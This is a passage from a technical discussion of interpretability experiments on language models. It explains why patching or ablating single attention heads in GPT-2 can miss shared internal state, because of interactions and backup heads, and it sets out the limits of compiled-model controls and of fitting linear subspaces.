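The model uses the record in both cases, but each direction of the experiment misses it once.

Real components come close to these extremes. In the task with John and Mary, the GPT-2 head with the largest second effect (2.575) had a first effect of only 0.294, because an interaction of −2.281 offset most of it. Four backup heads ranked between 4th and 12th by the second effect but between 15th and 128th by the first. Heads that detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern, with almost no second effect.

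A result for one site therefore depends on the state of the rest of the model, and results for single sites don't predict the result for a group. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that disabling the 26 heads known to perform this task lowered the score difference between the names by 4.75, but disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the 26 are working and push towards the wrong name when they are not. A series of failures at single sites could thus mean that the model stores the same content in several places, each sufficient on its own.

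For the four-story test, this means running the edits in both directions and copying the span's tokens together as well as separately. Three tokens have only seven combinations, but heads have too many to search them all. Using similar prompts reduces the problem. In GPT-2 small, the two effects ranked heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation fell to 0.509 when the prompts differed more, and to 0.15 in the medium-sized model.

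Running the test in both directions isn't enough if the model gives priority to the earlier sentences whenever they contradict the span. Such a model will ignore the span in either direction, even if it could answer from the span alone. The experimenter can check whether it can by hiding the earlier sentences from the question, as Wu and Shomali did. Their unmodified models could then hardly ever name the right item, so those models had no usable record apart from the text.

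Interactions also limit the choice of positive control. Researchers sometimes test their methods on transformers compiled from a known program, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interactions in 99 of 129 such models. A method that finds the shared state in a compiled model may therefore miss one in a trained model.

An experimenter is less likely to look in the wrong place here than with ordinary stories, because the final arrangement can't exist before the span. In an ordinary story, a record may be spread over many tokens.

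Fitting linear subspaces could still miss a shared state that the model encodes nonlinearly. Copying the complete state transfers any code, linear or not, so a nonlinear code can't explain why a complete copy fails. But if the complete copy changes every answer while no fitted subspace transfers between questions, the model may have one shared state in a nonlinear code or a separate state for each question. A more flexible fitting method may not distinguish these two cases. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a proof that this kind of analysis is uninformative when the fitted map can take any form, so a sufficiently flexible map could find a shared state whether or not the model has one.
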